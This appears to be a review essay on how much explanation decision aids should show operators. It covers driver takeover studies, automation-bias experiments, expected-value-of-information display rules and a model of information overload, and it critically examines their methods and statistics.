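A driver who has to take control of a car has much less time to ask questions than a student choosing a vehicle. In *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, Taylor, Wang and Jeon (2023) put 30 drivers in a simulated car that drove itself most of the time. When the car reached its limits, for instance in fog or at a construction site, a humanoid robot asked the driver to take over.

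Each driver made two journeys of about seven minutes. On the first, a proactive robot told the driver what was happening or what to do, then immediately explained why. On the second, a different robot gave only the first part unless the driver asked for more by saying "more information", which they could do up to twice per event. The robots gave 15 of the drivers only true information, but one in every three pieces of information they gave the other 15 was false.

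Drivers didn't ask for detail often. Nine of the 30 never did, and only three asked on more than four events. Taylor and colleagues report no significant difference in requests between drivers with the accurate agent and those with the inaccurate one. That result deserves little weight because the article gives the same test statistic for two comparisons with different $p$-values, which cannot be right.

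With the on-demand agent, drivers who received false information complied with fewer takeover requests than drivers who received only true information ($p$ = 0.035). With the proactive agent, the two groups complied about equally. After taking over, drivers with the inaccurate agent also reached a higher top speed when it was proactive (about 90 km/h) than when it was on-demand (about 85 km/h). Taylor and colleagues conclude that the full explanation gave drivers unjustified confidence in an unreliable agent. If they are right, giving reasons only on request would make people less likely to trust a poor system.

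The experiment supports that conclusion only weakly. Drivers ignored 9 of 240 takeover requests, so the difference in compliance comes from a few events. The proactive agent always came first, so that drivers would know what they could ask for later. Drivers in the inaccurate condition had therefore heard false statements for a whole journey before they used the on-demand agent. Their lower compliance may reflect that experience, and practice at taking over could also have affected their speed. The two agents weren't equally inaccurate either, since drivers who didn't ask the on-demand agent for more heard fewer false statements.

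Ignoring a takeover request is also different from catching an error, because the car issued the request when it had reached its limits, even if part of the explanation was false. A driver who refused to take over in fog may have been rejecting a correct request, which would count as disuse. Compliance shows how much drivers trusted the agent, but the study has no measure equivalent to the correct rejection rate.

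The type of agent had no detectable effect on how fast drivers took over. Drivers needed an average of 1.5 seconds with accurate information and 2.5 seconds with inaccurate information. Timing started when the robot finished saying "please take over", so these figures exclude any time drivers spent listening.

Drivers thought the on-demand agent responded more quickly and made it clearer how to interact with it. They didn't trust it more, and they said it took more effort to use. Eighteen of the 30 preferred the proactive agent. Many drivers said the shorter message left them uncertain and anxious, and some thought having to ask was dangerous when they needed to act. Those who preferred the on-demand agent liked its brevity and the sense of control.

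### Why the results differ

Only Vered and colleagues found that requests saved time, and only their experiment compared requests with making people open every part of the explanation. On the vehicle task, the alternative was a set of graphs already on the screen. The time saved may therefore have come from skipping steps, so a designer who replaces a persistent display with a button shouldn't count on a similar gain.

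The starting screen may explain why people asked more often in the 2020 experiment (68%) than on the vehicle task (41%). In the early version of the 2020 experiment, anyone who didn't ask saw a recommendation with no explanation, and students got only about half of the decisions right. On the vehicle task, the starting screen came with a map that had everything needed to work out the answer, and students accepted nearly nine in ten correct recommendations without the graphs. If people ask when a decision looks hard, they should ask more on the harder task. The difference in request rates is therefore weak evidence of which group used its requests better.

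On-demand detail may also have failed to help because the detail itself offered little benefit. Fixed high detail didn't reliably improve sensitivity over the whole task in either 2025 experiment. This explains the first experiment well, but it fits the second less well. There, the effect of the fixed high screen was close to that in the programme's earlier experiments, even though the overall test fell short of significance ($p$ = 0.07). Tatasciore and colleagues consider it "far less likely" that a missing benefit explains the second result. Students in that experiment had something to gain from the graphs and could open them instantly, but the on-demand display still didn't improve their accuracy.

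The experimental conditions also favored detail on request, because opening the graphs caused no delay or clutter. Operators would probably ask for detail less often if their displays took several seconds to load.

The participants limit how far all of these findings generalise. Vered and colleagues' early version and both 2025 experiments used students, and the drivers averaged 25 years old. Students on the vehicle task were still improving when the experiments ended. An experienced operator may be better at recognising when a recommendation needs checking, or may have learned to do without the graphs. Tatasciore and colleagues also expect people to ask for detail more often when the system is less reliable than their Recommender, which was 80% reliable.

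### The comparison that would settle the matter

A decisive experiment would compare an on-demand display with a persistent one that contains the same detail, on the same missions, with operators who have practised until they stop improving. It would need many wrong recommendations to measure reliably how often operators reject them. In the 2025 experiments, a student who opened the graphs on 43% of missions would have seen them for only about four of the ten wrong recommendations in a block. The experimenters should also decide in advance how large a difference would matter in practice. Otherwise, a result of "no reliable difference" could mean either that the displays are equally good or that the experiment was too small to detect a difference.

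A third group could show whether choosing matters in itself. Each person in it would be paired with someone in the on-demand group and would have no button, but would get the graphs on exactly the missions for which their partner had asked for them, so both would see the same amount of detail at the same points. If the partner with the button caught more errors, the benefit would have to come from making the choice, from the closer reading that follows it, or from getting help when that particular person needed it.

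To test whether the graphs help when people want them, the software could also withhold them for a random share of requests, with the operators' prior consent. Missions with granted and refused requests would then be equally hard on average, so they could be compared. Tatasciore and colleagues could not make a similar comparison between missions in which operators opened the graphs and those in which they didn't, because the difficulty could differ. Adding a delay of a few seconds for some operators would show how much less often people request the detail when they have to wait for it.

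## Why operators leave detail unopened, and what prompts them to look

With an on-demand display, operators have to decide whether detail is worth opening before they have seen it. An operator who thinks the advice is fine has little reason to open the bar graphs, and with them closed, the screen shows less that could raise a doubt.

### How often wrong advice meets closed detail

The Recommender in the 2025 experiments was wrong on 20% of missions, and students opened the detail on 41%. If they were equally likely to open it whether the advice was right or wrong, the share of missions with both wrong advice and closed detail is

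$$0.20 \times (1 - 0.41) \approx 0.12$$

That is about 12 missions in 100. On another 8, the advice is wrong and the detail is open.

The calculation assumes that requests and errors are independent. The 2025 results neither confirm nor contradict this, because Tatasciore and colleagues report how requests varied with difficulty and risk, but not whether students asked more often when the advice was wrong. In the first experiment, students chose whether to request detail before the advice appeared, so odd-looking advice could not have prompted them. Requests and errors could still be linked indirectly, because students asked more often when several conditions affected the vehicles, and each extra condition gave the Recommender another chance to go wrong. In the second experiment, students could respond to the advice itself. The 12 would fall to 8 if they opened the detail on 60% of the missions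 with wrong advice, and rise to 16 if they opened it on only 20%.

Some students in the second experiment never asked for detail, so they had it closed for all ten wrong recommendations in the on-demand block, far more than the average student.

An operator who leaves the graphs closed on 12 wrong recommendations in every 100 will not necessarily accept all 12, because the map can also reveal an error. In the 2024 experiment reported in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, students rejected just over 70% of wrong advice with either screen. At that rate, the operator would accept about three of the 12, and opening all the graphs would barely change that. Leaving detail unopened does more harm when it would make errors easier to find than these graphs do.

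### Effort and expected value

If people look at information only when they expect it to be worth the effort, whether they look at the bar graphs should depend on how likely the advice is to be wrong, how likely the graphs are to reveal the error, and how serious a mistake would be. With a Recommender that is right four times in five, most checks confirm what the operator would have done anyway.

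Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues tested this reasoning with mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022). Participants had to say which of four exits was the real way out. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route as a highlighted line. They could check the suggestion by following the line, which went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

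The first study had 340 participants and three sizes of maze. The highlighted route led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions in the largest maze, but made no difference in the small and medium ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected a benefit in the medium maze too. Their explanation is that solving a small maze takes about as little effort as checking the highlighted route, whereas in a large maze the route saves a lot of work. In their later studies, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the explanation was easier to check, and when correct answers paid more.

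The explanations in these studies were always visible, so the results show whether people used them, not whether they would have clicked to see them. The results still suggest why students might leave the vehicle graphs closed. To use the graphs, the operator has to compare them with the map, which is much of the work of solving the mission unaided. In the maze, by contrast, the highlighted line contains the evidence of the error.

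In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When something broke, an automated aid displayed a diagnosis. Students could check it against tank levels, flow readings and history graphs, but they had to click to open each one, and it stayed visible for ten seconds. The experimenters had worked out in advance which checks each diagnosis needed.

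In the first of two experiments, 42 students with a diagnostic aid completed 97.6% of the necessary checks when two readings were enough, 93.1% when they needed three or four, and 91.1% when they also had to adjust the system to test the diagnosis. The extra effort reduced checking only slightly. These students had trained for hours and had instructions to check every diagnosis. The readings were also their only evidence against the aid, whereas a student on the vehicle task always has the map.

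Higher stakes should also make checking more worthwhile. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, participants could pay to check the automation's advice with a calculator. When a wrong decision carried a higher penalty, they checked more often, rejected more of the wrong advice and reported a higher workload.

Risk had no such effect on requests for the bar graphs in the 2025 study. Tatasciore and colleagues also did not find that students rejected more wrong advice or took longer on high-risk missions. This suggests that students weren't responding to high risk by studying the map more carefully, which they might have done because the graphs only repeat the Recommender's own sums. The risk label seems to have had little effect on how they worked. Students had to rate each mission's difficulty just before choosing a screen, which may have drawn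 their attention away from the risk.

### Misjudging one's own need

To judge when to ask for detail, operators need to know roughly how often they would be right on their own and how often the advice is right. In the 2024 experiment, students practising without the Recommender chose the correct vehicle on 82% to 84% of missions, while the Recommender was right on 75%. Students who knew this would have had good reason to look more closely whenever the advice conflicted with their own view. Yet when the advice was wrong, students in the experiment chose correctly only 72% or 73% of the time. The practice missions may have been easier, so the comparison is rough.

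The life-support simulation offers a fairer comparison because everyone faced the same fault. Thirteen of the 14 students working without an aid diagnosed it correctly, but 18 of the 42 whose aid gave a wrong diagnosis accepted that diagnosis. Most of those 18 could probably have found the right answer without the aid.

Neither experiment asked people how much help they thought they needed, so the evidence that they misjudge it is indirect. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest this misjudgment as one reason why students may have asked for detail too rarely. They propose showing a difficulty score for each mission, perhaps adjusted to the person's record on unaided missions. This could help students who overrate their skill, but it would not help on easy missions where the advice is wrong, such as the rain mission.

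### A run of correct advice

The longer a system keeps being right, the less reason its operator has to check it. Manzey and colleagues tested this in their second experiment, with 88 engineering students. The aid gave either five or twenty correct diagnoses before a final wrong one. Half of the students had seen it fail once at the start of the session. The table shows how many in each group of 22 followed the final wrong diagnosis.

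| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 | 3 |
| One earlier failure | 0 | 2 |

A longer run of correct advice did not make students more likely to follow the wrong diagnosis. Seeing an earlier failure made them less likely to follow it: 2 of 44 were misled, compared with 9 of 44 who had not seen one ($p$ < 0.03). With numbers this small, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of the longer run.

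Among students who worked through all twenty correct diagnoses, those who had seen an early failure completed 97.4% of the necessary checks, compared with 92.0% for the others. The failure also lowered trust, which took about twenty correct diagnoses to recover. Checking stayed high throughout, so operators can regain trust in a system without becoming careless.

Students in the first experiment checked less over time, but the readings they dropped were useful but not essential. They kept opening the essential ones at a steady rate of about 93%. Someone who only counted clicks might have mistaken the decline for growing neglect.

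Habit explains little of why students left detail unopened on the vehicle task, because the Recommender was wrong on one mission in five and they got feedback after each mission, so they saw it fail often. Habit is a greater concern with a system that fails once in several months, which an experiment lasting a few hours can't reproduce. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concludes that both experts and novices neglect to monitor automation when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice doesn't fix this.

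### Time pressure

An operator in a hurry can save time by accepting the system's advice without checking it. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, people used an automated aid to look for targets in a simulated uninhabited aircraft task. Those under time pressure were more likely to depend on the aid, which helped them when the aid was highly reliable. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports a similar shift in a task resembling passport control.

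*Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* found no sign that people relied more on the aid under time pressure. The aid was 85% reliable, and people were more accurate without it, so they had little to gain from relying on it. The article also notes that earlier experiments had used much tighter deadlines, which may have left people no choice but to rely on the aid. Time pressure probably increases reliance when people don't have time to check properly and the aid is more accurate than a guess.

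These experiments measured reliance on advice, not how often people opened detail. Time pressure is also unlikely to explain why students left the graphs closed on the vehicle task, since they usually decided in about half the time allowed. Tatasciore and Loft tested a shorter deadline on that task, but they set the level of detail themselves, so their results don't show whether time pressure stops people from asking for more.

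Of the four causes, effort and low expected value fit the 2025 results best. Students were free to ask and had time to spare, but the graphs would seldom have changed their decision.

### Opening the detail without taking it in

People can open the detail and still miss the error. Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis in the first life-support experiment, 11 had opened every reading needed to tell that it was wrong.

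Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than when the aid was right, presumably because the numbers didn't fit. Those who missed it spent no longer than usual.

In the second experiment, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as each student had decided, and asked what the readings had shown. Of the eleven students who had followed the wrong diagnosis, six had not completed the checks. The other five had, but only one could report the readings correctly. Three said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it had been much lower. All but four of the 77 students who caught the error could recall the readings they had checked.

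Across the two experiments, 16 of the 29 students who were wrong had the contradicting evidence open. Someone looking only at a record of clicks would wrongly conclude that all 16 had verified the advice. A designer who judges an on-demand display by how often people use the button could make the same mistake.

### Feedback, warnings and practice with failures

Operators can be told when they trust the system too much or too little, but in *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* such feedback did not make students use the advice more accurately. A message to slow down and check is only a general reminder to be careful, so the student still has to find out which recommendation is wrong and why.

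General warnings have the same limitation. Manzey and colleagues warned their students that the aid was imperfect and told them to check its diagnoses, but 18 of 42 still accepted the wrong one. Warnings may at least change where people look. In *Check the box!*, a study of AI-based personnel selection, participants whose instructions alerted them to system errors averaged 74 seconds and 22 clicks on one set of detailed pages, compared with 48 seconds and 12 clicks in the control group. But they spent only about half as long on the main pages at the same level, and people varied so much within each group that the averages are weak evidence.

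There is better evidence for the effect of seeing the system fail. In the second life-support experiment, one early failure made students less likely to follow a later wrong diagnosis, but it did not detectably increase the time they spent checking. The 2010 review concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent people from following wrong advice. The later result suggests that experiencing a failure firsthand can make people less likely to do so, at least for the rest of a session.

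Experiencing automation failures in training may have only a narrow effect. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey gave some of their 24 participants training in which the automation sometimes missed a fault, and only told others that failures might occur. Those who had experienced the misses watched more closely for faults that raised no alarm, but they checked the aid's diagnoses no more carefully and followed wrong ones just as often. Trainers would therefore need to stage each kind of error that matters, including confident recommendations that leave something out. They can do this in a simulator, but planting wrong advice in real missions would be dangerous.

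### Showing the system's confidence case by case

Unlike general feedback, a confidence label can direct attention to particular missions. The table breaks down results for the 67 students in the 2024 experiment who saw the Recommender's "somewhat" and "highly" confident labels.

| | "Somewhat" confident | "Highly" confident |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations per 100 missions | 30 | 45 |
| Wrong recommendations per 100 missions | 20 | 5 |
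| Right advice accepted | 87% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 74% | 64% |
| Time for a correct decision | 12.0 s | 10.3 s |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.47 | 4.18 |

With the lower label, students took longer and were readier to disagree, but they were no better at telling right advice from wrong.

On an on-demand display, the labels could help operators decide when to open the detail. Someone who opened it only for "somewhat" confident advice would see it on half the missions, including 20 of the 25 with wrong recommendations. Opening it on half the missions at random would cover only 12 or 13 of those. But the graphs did little for students on missions with the lower label. Students rejected 74% of the wrong advice on those missions with the low screen and 75% with the high one.

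Confidence information has worked better elsewhere. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* describes an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter (2006) in which pilots dealt with in-flight icing. Pilots who saw the aid's confidence for each case were less prone to follow wrong advice than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. But low-confidence advice was right just 25% of the time, so pilots could do well by rejecting all of it, and some did. If such advice were right 60% of the time, rejecting it all would discard more good recommendations than bad ones.

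The method is weakest when the system is confidently wrong. In the 2024 experiment, five of every 25 wrong recommendations were labeled "highly" confident, and students accepted more than a third of these. In real use, a larger share of wrong recommendations could get that label, because software calculates confidence from the information it has. If the rain was left out of the calculation, the omission won't lower the score, and an operator who opens detail only when confidence is low would leave it closed on this mission.

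### Agents that call for attention

Software can also alert the operator instead of waiting for a request. Archibald, Calder and colleagues (2021), in *Observable and Attention-Directing BDI Agents for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, describe how to build such alerts into a common type of agent program, the belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent. It stores statements about the world as beliefs, goals as desires, and the tasks it is carrying out as intentions.

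Archibald and colleagues started from a language in which the program discarded any task that could go no further, without recording whether it had succeeded or failed. They gave each task a status (pending, active, success or failure) and added rules that create a new task when a particular belief becomes true. In their example, an uninhabited aircraft with a faulty engine lands and parks itself. The belief that it has parked triggers a task that sends its position to a human teammate. Designers can write several such rules for the same situation and revise them later.

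Archibald and colleagues used model-checking software, which works through the states a program can reach, to verify that the rules behave as intended. This can establish that the aircraft sends the message, but experiments with people are needed to find out whether a busy operator notices and understands it. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites some encouraging evidence from Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), who found benefits from alarms with an intermediate warning, such as "potentially too high", over alarms with only two states. Their participants were also doing a second task, which may be when a graded alert is most useful.

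Alerts interrupt operators, who may learn to ignore them if most are unimportant. They also depend on what the software can detect. An engine fault is easy to flag because a sensor detects it. On the rain mission, the agent has no belief that its calculation is incomplete, so no rule triggers an alert. A separate program could compare the conditions on the map with those in the Recommender's calculation and flag any that are missing. But if the map data are available in a form that allows this comparison, it would be better to correct the Recommender.

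### Deciding before the advice appears

Operators who form their own view before seeing the system's advice can catch errors it makes with high confidence, because the disagreement alerts them even when the software detects no problem. Requiring this step is one of several designs that researchers call cognitive forcing functions, which make people think before they can rely on the advice. Another is to delay the explanation.

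Vasconcelos and colleagues report that Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested such designs and found that they made people accept less wrong advice, but also less right advice. People performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a designer who relies on user ratings may reject the most effective ones.

*Human performance consequences of automated decision aids: The impact of time pressure* reports from two experiments that a decision aid reduced the harm from time pressure only when its advice came after the person's own assessment. Even so, people working with the aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

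A rough calculation shows what this could do for the vehicle task. Suppose that operators are right on 83% of missions unaided, as in the 2024 practice missions, that the Recommender is right on 80%, and that their errors are independent. Since there are only two vehicles, they disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong:

$$0.83 \times 0.20 + 0.17 \times 0.80 \approx 0.30$$

Operators who opened the detail only after disagreeing with the Recommender would do so on about 30 missions in 100. These missions would include about 17 of the 20 wrong recommendations, compared with 8 if requests were unrelated to errors. The operators would also make fewer requests than students did in 2025. On the remaining three, the operator would make the same mistake as the Recommender, so no disagreement would prompt them to open the detail. Such shared mistakes would be more common if the missions that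 mislead the Recommender also tend to mislead people, for instance because both overlook the same condition.

This design takes more of the operator's time. Students took about 14 seconds to reach a correct decision on the practice missions, and they would then have to read the advice and settle any disagreement. That might fit within a 30-second limit but not a 12-second one, and it would use up most of the time the Recommender saves. Disagreements would also be hard to settle, because on these figures the operator is the one who is wrong in nearly half of them.

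## Calculating whether a piece of information is worth showing

Checking advice pays off when the better decisions it brings outweigh the time it takes. If $p_0$ is the chance of a correct decision without a piece of information and $p_1$ the chance with it, a display should show it when

$$(p_1 - p_0)\,L > k\,t$$

where $L$ is the cost of an error, $t$ is the reading time and $k$ is the cost of each second of delay.

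In an invented example, a detail raises the chance of a correct decision from 0.80 to 0.90, an error does as much harm as 60 seconds of ordinary delay, and reading the detail takes 5 seconds. The expected benefit is equivalent to avoiding 0.10 × 60 = 6 seconds of delay, slightly more than the reading time, so the detail is just worth showing. In an emergency where each second of delay does twice as much harm, reading does as much harm as 10 seconds of ordinary delay. That exceeds the 6-second benefit, so the display should hide the detail.

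The second answer holds only if the harm from an error stays the same. If the only harm is lost time, such as the time spent recalling the wrong vehicle and sending the other, that harm doubles too. The gain is then 12 against 10, so the detail should stay. Urgency alone is therefore a poor reason to hide information, because errors often do more harm in emergencies too.

A single number for the improvement also doesn't show which errors the detail prevents. On the vehicle task, the bar graphs mostly stopped students from rejecting good advice, so a designer who multiplied the whole improvement by the harm from following bad advice would greatly overstate the graphs' value. The graphs are still worth showing because they saved students time.

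### Choosing data for space-shuttle engineers

In *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making*, Horvitz and Barry (1995) worked out a fuller version of this rule for flight engineers at NASA's Mission Control Center in Houston. The engineers monitored the Space Shuttle's engines on a screen crowded with pressures, temperatures and other readings. If something went wrong during a critical burn, they had to decide whether to continue, halt, or redirect fuel to other engines. Continuing could destroy the engine or the Shuttle, while halting too soon could force the Shuttle to ditch in the ocean.

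Horvitz and Barry's software used a Bayesian network, a model of how likely each fault is to produce each pattern of readings. From all the sensor data, it estimated the probability of every fault. To value a hidden reading, it would work out the best action for someone who saw only the current screen and the best action for someone who also saw the reading. It would then score both actions using the probabilities from all the data. The difference is the expected value of revealed information, or EVRI:

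$$\mathrm{EVRI}(e) = \mathrm{eu}[A^*(E+e)] - \mathrm{eu}[A^*(E)]$$

Here $E$ is the data on the screen, $e$ is the hidden reading, $A^*$ is the best action given the data in brackets, and $\mathrm{eu}$ is that action's expected utility, meaning its average benefit across the possible faults.

In an example with invented numbers, a warning could mean a real leak or a faulty sensor. Continuing the burn loses 100 points if the leak is real and nothing otherwise, and halting loses 20 points either way. From the main screen, a leak looks 10% likely, so continuing would lose 10 points on average and seems the better choice. A hidden graph of the tank's pressure over time would raise the probability to 60%. Continuing would then lose 60 points on average and halting would still lose 20, so the graph is worth 40 points.

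If the graph raised the probability only to 15%, continuing would still be the better choice, so the graph would be worth nothing. An engineer might want to know that the risk had grown by half, but in this calculation information has value only if it changes the action.

Horvitz and Barry then account for the delay. If the graph takes 10 seconds to read and each second of delay subtracts one point, its net value is 30 points. If each second subtracts five points, the net value is −10 and the graph should stay hidden. In their full version, the outcome of every action depends on when the engineer takes it, so a delay can also change which action is best.

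Finding the best set of readings to show would mean comparing every combination, and twenty readings have more than a million combinations. Horvitz and Barry suggest valuing readings individually or in predefined groups, although valuing them individually can miss two readings that matter only together. They also describe a more cautious use, in which the software shows every reading and highlights the most valuable ones in colour, so an engineer can still find a reading that the software has undervalued.

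Horvitz and Barry's Vista-II system went into service in 1993. It listed likely faults and recommended actions, and the main Vista display expanded or shrank each subsystem's panel without moving it. But the EVRI calculation was used only in a prototype of the next version, where it controlled the highlighting. They report that experts and trainees were enthusiastic, but give no controlled comparison of people's decisions. They leave it to psychologists to measure how clutter slows people down and how a changing layout hinders them.

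### What the calculation assumes about the reader

EVRI assumes that the engineer reads everything on the screen, draws the same conclusions as the computer's model and chooses the best action. It also assumes that extra data slow the engineer down by a fixed amount but never cause confusion.

For less expert operators, Horvitz and Barry propose the expected value of displayed information (EVDI), which uses a prediction of what the operator will actually do. In the leak example, suppose a trainee would halt the burn 20% of the time without the pressure graph and 50% of the time with it. Halting instead of continuing saves 40 points, so the graph saves an average of (0.50 − 0.20) × 40 = 12 points. Subtracting 10 points for reading time leaves a net value of 2 points for the trainee, compared with 30 for the expert.

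The predictions are hard to get. Horvitz and Barry asked experienced trainers to start from the full model of the engine and remove the distinctions and connections that a trainee would not know about. This gave them a model of the trainee's beliefs, but they still had to guess the trainee's actions from it. They thought EVDI was promising for training, but preferred EVRI for live missions because only experts made the decisions there.

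More recent work separates the value of information from how people use it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of a signal as the most it could reduce expected loss if someone used it optimally, and notes that people may misread it or give it the wrong weight. In one task in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), an AI's predictions contained about 65% of the achievable information value and people's unaided decisions about 15%. When people could see the predictions, their decisions reached only about 30%. A designer who assumed optimal use would have overestimated the benefit several times over.

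The value of a message also depends on what the operator already knows. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) measures an explanation's value only by what it adds to the information already reflected in a person's decisions. On the rain mission, a message about rain is worth nothing to an operator who has already allowed for it.

Operators can also draw conclusions from what a system leaves out. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) finds that the best rule for choosing what to reveal becomes more complex when people also interpret why they are seeing it, and that such a rule may confuse less sophisticated users. If operators learn that a system shows detail only when it could change their decision, they can reasonably take the absence of detail as a sign that the advice is sound.

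That inference is dangerous when the software's model is wrong, because the same model is used to calculate what is worth showing. On the rain mission, showing the rain symbol would not change the action favoured by a calculation that ignores rain. The symbol's EVRI is therefore zero, and a display that followed the rule would hide the one item that reveals the mistake. Horvitz and Barry's model partly protects against this by allowing for sensor failures, and they wanted later versions to estimate the reliability of their own conclusions. Neither measure helps with a condition missing from the model. Horvitz and Barry also suggest showing the smallest set of data that supports the model's preferred action, which would give an operator little reason to question a wrong one.

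A related method for robots has the same weakness. *Autonomous Justification for Enabling Explainable Decision Support in Human-Robot Teaming* (Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues) uses the value of information to decide when a robot should justify a recommendation. It focuses especially on important decisions that people find confusing or unexpected. A justification could persuade someone not to reject good advice, but if the robot is wrong, it could also persuade them to drop a correct objection.

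### How coarse a summary can be

Instead of deciding whether to show an item, a designer can ask how far to simplify it. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, treat an explanation as a summary $Z$ of detailed facts $X$, from which a person has to predict something useful, $Y$. The information bottleneck method looks for the summary that maximises

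$$I(Y;Z) - \beta\,I(X;Z)$$

The first term, informativeness, is the number of bits the summary carries about $Y$. The second term, complexity, is the number of bits of the original detail that the summary keeps. A larger $\beta$ penalises complexity more and produces a coarser summary.

Identifying one of 25 equally likely squares on a grid takes about 4.6 bits. A map that merges the squares into eight regions conveys at most 3 bits about the location, and a map with two regions conveys at most 1 bit. Merging squares with similar values loses little useful information, but merging squares with very different values makes the map misleading. Sanneman and colleagues measure this loss as distortion, the average squared error of the best prediction possible from the summary.

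Two online experiments, with 45 people each after exclusions, tested whether distortion tracks people's understanding and whether complexity tracks their workload. In the first, every square of a five-by-five grid carried a reward, and participants saw a heat map that grouped the squares into one to eight regions. They ranked features of the grid by importance, drew the most rewarding path they could, and answered the NASA-TLX workload questions. The second experiment attached rewards to colours. Some maps grouped the items by an irrelevant property, such as a square's column, so that distortion could vary while complexity stayed the same.

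The table gives the correlations, where 1 or −1 would be a perfect relationship and 0 none.

| Task | Distortion and ranking score | Distortion and path score | Complexity and workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, random rewards | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Grid, gradual rewards | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 ($p$ = 0.13) |
| Colours, gradual rewards | −0.47 | no reliable link | 0.24 ($p$ = 0.06) |
| Colours, stepped rewards | −0.40 | no reliable link | 0.18 ($p$ = 0.11) |

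People consistently understood less when distortion was higher. The link between complexity and workload was weaker, and only the random grid showed it clearly on its own, although it was significant in both experiments when Sanneman and colleagues pooled the two tasks and allowed for differences between people. The path scores may have failed in the colour experiment because participants had to apply what they learned from one picture to another, a reminder that bits don't measure how well a picture is drawn.

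Sanneman and colleagues suggest setting a limit on workload, finding the complexity that corresponds to it, and choosing the least distorted summary at that complexity. Their participants had no time limit and no vehicles to supervise, so the experiments can't establish a workload limit for a live display. The method also needs the true rewards to build a good summary.

The choice of $Y$ is crucial for an operator who has to catch errors. A label that marks one of two equally likely vehicles as "better" carries one bit, which is enough to follow the Recommender but not to check it. On the rain mission, even a perfect summary of the Recommender's score would not include the rain.

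### A model of depleted control

Neither approach considers what the operator has already had to absorb. Margondai and Mouloua (2026), in *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI*, make this history the centre of a mathematical model published in January. They track a person's sense of control over decisions, $A$, which they call autonomy, as it drifts up or down with random fluctuations:

$$dA = \mu(I)\,A\,dt + \sigma A\,dW$$

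The first term is the steady trend over a short time $dt$. The second adds random variation in attention, with $\sigma$ setting its size. The trend depends on the amount of information, $I$, through the drift function

$$\mu(I) = \mu_0 - \beta I - \gamma I^2$$

With no information, the sense of control grows at the rate $\mu_0$. Information slows this growth, and large amounts do so disproportionately. The threshold $I^*$ is the amount at which growth turns into decline:

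$$I^* = \frac{-\beta + \sqrt{\beta^2 + 4\gamma\mu_0}}{2\gamma}$$

With the invented values $\mu_0 = 0.06$, $\beta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, the square root is 0.05 and $I^*$ is 0.04 / 0.02 = 2. The average sense of control grows by about 4% per unit of time at level 1 and shrinks by about 6% at level 3. If a person's sense of control falls to a lower boundary, they stop using the system's help. Margondai and Mouloua set this boundary lower for people with more working memory, so these people can take in more before giving up.

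They then calculate when a system should provide information. Under the resulting policy, the system provides information at the maximum rate while the expected benefit outweighs the drawbacks, and otherwise provides none. They describe this as explaining freely while the person has spare capacity and stopping when that capacity runs low. Withholding information stops the amount from growing, but the model has no way to remove what is already on the screen, so a person already above $I^*$ tends to keep losing their sense of control.

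The support for the policy comes from simulation, not human data. Margondai and Mouloua ran thousands of simulated sessions, and the results matched the model's predictions. Since the simulations use the model's own equations, this checks the mathematics but doesn't show how people behave. In a further comparison, the calculated policy scored 7.8 for decision quality, against 6.4 for maximum information and 4.1 for none. Margondai and Mouloua had assumed that quality rises with information and then falls, so an advantage for an intermediate amount is unsurprising. The simulated users abandoned the system in 47% of sessions under the calculated policy, compared with 10% when it explained nothing.

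One result contradicts the policy's rationale. The article states that people with a stronger sense of control can tolerate more information, but the threshold it reports for the middle of a session is roughly $3.2 - 1.5A$, where $A$ is the person's sense of control. The threshold is 1.7 at the starting level of $A = 1$ and 2.45 at half that level, so the system would stop explaining sooner to the person who feels more in control.

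A more basic omission from the depletion model is the harm a wrong recommendation would do. The reward it maximises has three parts: decision quality, which depends only on the amount of information; a penalty for lost autonomy; and a penalty for providing information. By contrast, the payoffs in a reconnaissance experiment that adjusted transparency to estimated trust and workload did include the stakes of a wrong recommendation. Under the basic rule, if an error would do ten times as much harm, the same detail is worth ten times as many seconds of reading. A system using the depletion model would withhold the same explanation from a tired operator whether the mistake would waste fuel or sink a ship.

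### The experiment behind the overload claim

Margondai and Mouloua cite a study of 199 people, *To Trust or to Think* by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), as evidence that decisions improve with some transparency and get worse with too much. The study's results show no such pattern, and the experiment varied when and how an AI's advice appeared, not how much explanation came with it.

Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three "cognitive forcing" designs, in which they clicked to see the suggestion, made their own choice before seeing it, or waited 30 seconds for it.

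| | No AI | Immediate advice | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Difficulty rating (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |

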